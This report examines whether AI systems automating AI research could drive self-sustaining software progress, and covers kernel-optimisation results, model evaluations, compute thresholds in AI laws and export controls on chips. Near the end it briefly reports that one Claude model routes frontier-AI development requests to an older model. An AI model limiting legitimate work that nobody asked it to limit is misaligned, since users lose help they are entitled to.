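Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up even if nobody buys more chips. In their models, research improves software, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two such models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both split AI research into many tasks, estimate how much effective compute it takes to automate them, and convert the resulting research effort into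 software efficiency.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when such a loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In its simplest form, the condition is

(g_A / g_R) × u × 6.5 > 1,

where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and u is the gain in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The 6.5 is the number of points that a model gains when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1 and u has to exceed 15%.

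The paper's rough estimate of u is 9%, which comes from spreading the fourfold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points that Claude gained from February 2025 to Opus 4.8. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On these numbers the loop does not sustain itself, but that result depends on what the annual growth in efficiency includes. The table applies the same formula to other rates of efficiency growth, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold.

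| What counts as software progress | Growth per year | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer FLOP for the same result | 3 | 15% |
| The same, plus higher utilization | 3.3 | 14% |
| The same, plus more chips per run | 5.6 | 10% |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 7% |

Adding utilization, which Epoch AI found to grow by a factor of 1.1 a year, makes little difference. The third row also credits software with the growth in chips per run, a factor of 1.7 a year, on the grounds that sharding and model parallelism made it possible. With that extreme choice, the condition is almost met. At Ho's rate, which excludes systems software and includes data and later stages of training, even an estimate of 9% would be enough.

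The third row would be badly misleading for a company with a fixed cluster. Suppose automated researchers did ten years' worth of work in one year, with gains at past rates. Reducing the FLOP needed for the same result would give a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Higher utilization would give a factor of 2.6, but a cluster that starts at 40% can gain at most 2.5. Growth in chips per run would give a factor of about 200, but a fixed cluster can't add chips. Extrapolating 5.6-fold annual growth therefore predicts a gain of 31 million, while the cluster could reach at most 148,000, even if ideas don't get harder to find.

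Methods for combining chips may still help a little without new purchases, because companies don't use all their chips for one run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. Such a company could make its largest run up to ten times as large if its software could coordinate the chips, but it could do this only once and would have to pause its experiments during the run.

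In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho raises a related problem for these forecasts. The models assume that software progress comes from research effort, alone or combined with compute for experiments, and to Ho's knowledge none of them treats larger training runs as a source. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the measured progress came from enlarging runs, and automated researchers on a fixed cluster could not repeat that part.

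Ho's higher rate of progress makes an explosive acceleration more likely, while this compute bottleneck makes it less likely. Ho now considers it less likely overall, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold software gain in a year. New methods might work well without extra compute, and better data might get around the bottleneck. Sharding and model parallelism can't get around it because they have no effect on a single chip. A forecast based on FLOP efficiency excludes them, which is right for a fixed cluster, but it also excludes the limited gain such a cluster could still make from higher utilization.

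Automation may also produce a burst of systems progress that soon ends. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expects AI to help most where results are cheap to check. An AI system can check a new kernel in minutes by comparing its output and speed with the old one's, while testing a new architecture requires training a model. The paper shows why progress on one part then stalls, using the example of two necessary processes whose costs add up:

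1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If arithmetic and waiting for data each take half of a training step, removing all the waiting only doubles the speed. A forecaster who treated the first year of such gains as a new trend would therefore overestimate the gains in the second year.

### What AI systems have sped up so far

AI systems already write fast kernels. *Import AI 439* (Clark, 2026) quotes Meta's results for KernelEvolve, a system that generates and tunes kernels. It made one normalization routine on Meta's own chips 17 times as fast, two routines in ranking models 4 and 2.5 times as fast, and a search routine 1.25 times as fast. It also produced correct code for all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test. When KernelBench came out in February 2025, the best model managed 4% of the hardest tasks.

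These are speedups of single routines. If the normalization routine took 5% of a training step, making it 17 times as fast would shorten the step by 4.7%.

Larger numbers come from tests with small models. According to Data Science Dojo, Claude Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small model almost 70-fold in one of Anthropic's tests. Better utilization can speed up a well-tuned program by at most a factor of two or three, so either the starting program was slow or Claude found ways to use fewer FLOP.

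Anthropic did not run its automated research tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR found that it performed markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but thought Anthropic might have trained these models specifically for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 did less well at open-ended research. Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its overall pace of research that it could attribute to AI.

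Work on large systems involves a lot of debugging as well as optimization, and AI is less reliable at debugging. In its CoBench test, Anthropic gives a model an old snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

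OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The 79% figure may matter more for training, because agents that watch runs around the clock could catch faulty hardware sooner. Better detection of such faults was among the fixes that made Reflection AI's relaunched run more productive, though such gains are also limited.

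None of these tests measured how much AI-written code speeds up a full training run on thousands of chips. They give reason to expect fast progress on small, easily checked parts, but less evidence about redesigning a distributed system.

### Laws that count operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Both laws count fine-tuning and other later training as well as pretraining.

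Neither threshold depends on the number format. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. Two runs can therefore have the same legal status but require very different amounts of hardware time. The table shows how long 1,000 Rubin GPUs would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

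| Number format | Utilization | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 145 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 72 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 17 |
| 4-bit | 40% | 8 |

Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, makes sense if the threshold is meant to identify capable models. A model's loss depends mainly on the number of training operations, and shorter formats raise the loss only a little. Weighting each operation by its number of bits would be worse, because a developer could then perform four times as many operations in 4 bits as in 16 before reaching the threshold.

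Recomputed operations are harder to handle. Suppose two companies train identical models that require 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. One has enough memory to store all the activations. The other uses full recomputation, so its chips perform 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training, which, read literally, includes the repeated operations. Only the second company would then exceed the threshold, although its model is no more capable.

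The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow developers to estimate training compute from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture and data. A hardware estimate based on hardware FLOP utilization includes the operations repeated by activation checkpointing, while an architecture estimate based on 6ND leaves them out. The architecture estimate is better for a threshold meant to track capability, because checkpointing changes only how the chips do the calculation.

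Algorithmic progress in the narrow sense weakens these thresholds over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year takes 7 × 10²⁴ the next and drops below the EU's threshold. Sharding and better utilization make it easier to reach the threshold, but a model still needs as many operations as before. Counting them as algorithmic progress would lead a regulator to lower the threshold too quickly.

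The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Hardware efficiency affects how many companies can afford a run above the threshold, which may be a reason to change the rules, but it doesn't change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do.

A law can also set its threshold by cost. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. Under this test, software that raises utilization can lower a run's cost enough to take it out of the law's scope without changing the model. The 4-bit run in the table would cost about a ninth as much as the 16-bit run at the same utilization.

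### Export controls and link speed

The US export controls of October 2022 restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that had the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but exchanged data with nearby chips at 400 GB/s instead of 900. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better algorithms can produce meaningful advances despite limited hardware. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about an eleventh as many GPU hours as Llama 3.1 405B's, but almost all of the difference comes from doing less arithmetic, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts.

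Speed per chip is one measure of what the systems work achieved. Dividing the FLOP by the GPU hours gives about 330 teraFLOP/s for each of DeepSeek's H800s and 340 for each of Meta's H100s. DeepSeek came close to Meta's speed with links less than half as fast. The comparison is loose, because DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and smaller cluster both raise its speed, while a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's usually runs less efficiently than a dense model like Meta's.

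DeepSeek's workaround overlapped communication with computation through DualPipe, but set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which restricts the router's choices. Still, restricting link speed alone was evidently a weak control. The US government dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023 and extended the controls to the H800. Methods such as DiLoCo, which need far less bandwidth between groups of chips, would have further weakened a link-speed limit.

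DeepSeek's run doesn't show that software can replace arithmetic speed or large numbers of chips. The H800 matched the H100 in memory and peak speed, so the run didn't test a limit on either. A limit on memory per chip might also be weak, because full sharding lets a developer spread the model states over more chips. A limit on total arithmetic would be harder to get around with systems software, which can raise utilization only to 100%. Beyond that, a developer would need algorithms that use fewer FLOP.

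Current US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 gets nearly the same score at 8 bits as at 16, since it does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length. This suits a rule about hardware, but the score doesn't reflect gains from learning to train with shorter numbers. For example, DeepSeek's 8-bit methods made its chips more useful without changing their rating.

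Developers also need compute for experiments before the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that Chinese companies, as well as OpenAI, use most of their research compute for experiments. If DeepSeek's final run of 2.8 million GPU hours had also been 10% of the total, the whole project would have taken 28 million. Josephson therefore expects export controls to make it harder to discover and test methods that work only at large scale, which would slow progress but not stop it.

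### Who can use these methods

Anyone can download PyTorch's sharding code, Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, so a university doesn't have to reinvent methods that once required a company's research team to develop. The benefit still depends on hardware, because full sharding raises the maximum model size only in proportion to the number of chips.

A model that fits in memory may also still take too long to train from scratch. MegaTrain can hold a 120-billion-parameter model on a machine with one GPU and enough CPU memory. At 250 teraFLOP/s, training that model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 220 years, while fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take a little over three days. For people with few chips, the memory methods mainly make it possible to adapt large models that others have trained.

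Large clusters also make it easier to find new methods. Josephson, who worked on the same study as Sanderson, cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a major concern and the benefit was hard to see, but it became important as models grew. Three methods that also work at small scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 in a 165-million-parameter model. Josephson estimates the gains from methods that need scale at 10 to 50 or more.

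Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The evidence for Josephson's figures is limited, since the study tested only small models and took the larger gains from the literature. The case is stronger for systems advances, because researchers needed large clusters to test most of the parallelism and sharding methods on Barnett's list.

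AI-written systems code may not spread as freely as the libraries did. According to Data Science Dojo, Claude Fable 5 passes requests about developing frontier language models to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own researchers and engineers used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release.
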